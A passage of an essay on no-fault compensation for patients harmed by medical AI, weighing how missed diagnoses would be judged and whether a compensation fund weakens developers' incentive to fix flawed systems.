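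The patient in the chest-pain case would have a good claim under such a scheme, because the treatment directly injured him. A missed diagnosis is harder to assess. If a system overlooks a cancer and the patient dies of it, the disease killed him, and someone has to decide whether his doctors should have found it sooner. Paying for every late diagnosis would compensate people whom no doctor or machine could have helped, but paying only when a competent doctor would have found the cancer would bring back much of the negligence test. Holm and colleagues acknowledge the general problem of deciding what counts as unexpected, but diagnostic AI would raise it often.

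The other common objection is that no-fault compensation weakens the incentive to prevent harm, since the fund pays however careless anyone was. Sie regards part of this as an advantage, because he doesn't want the fear of liability to deter people from developing and using medical AI. But a developer that knows its system fails for a certain group of patients should have a financial reason to fix it. Holm and colleagues suggest that the fund could pay the patient first and then try to recover the money from a developer whose design was at fault. The fund would face the same opaque software that keeps individual patients from winning in court, but it could compare claims from many hospitals and find that a system kept failing the same kind of patient.
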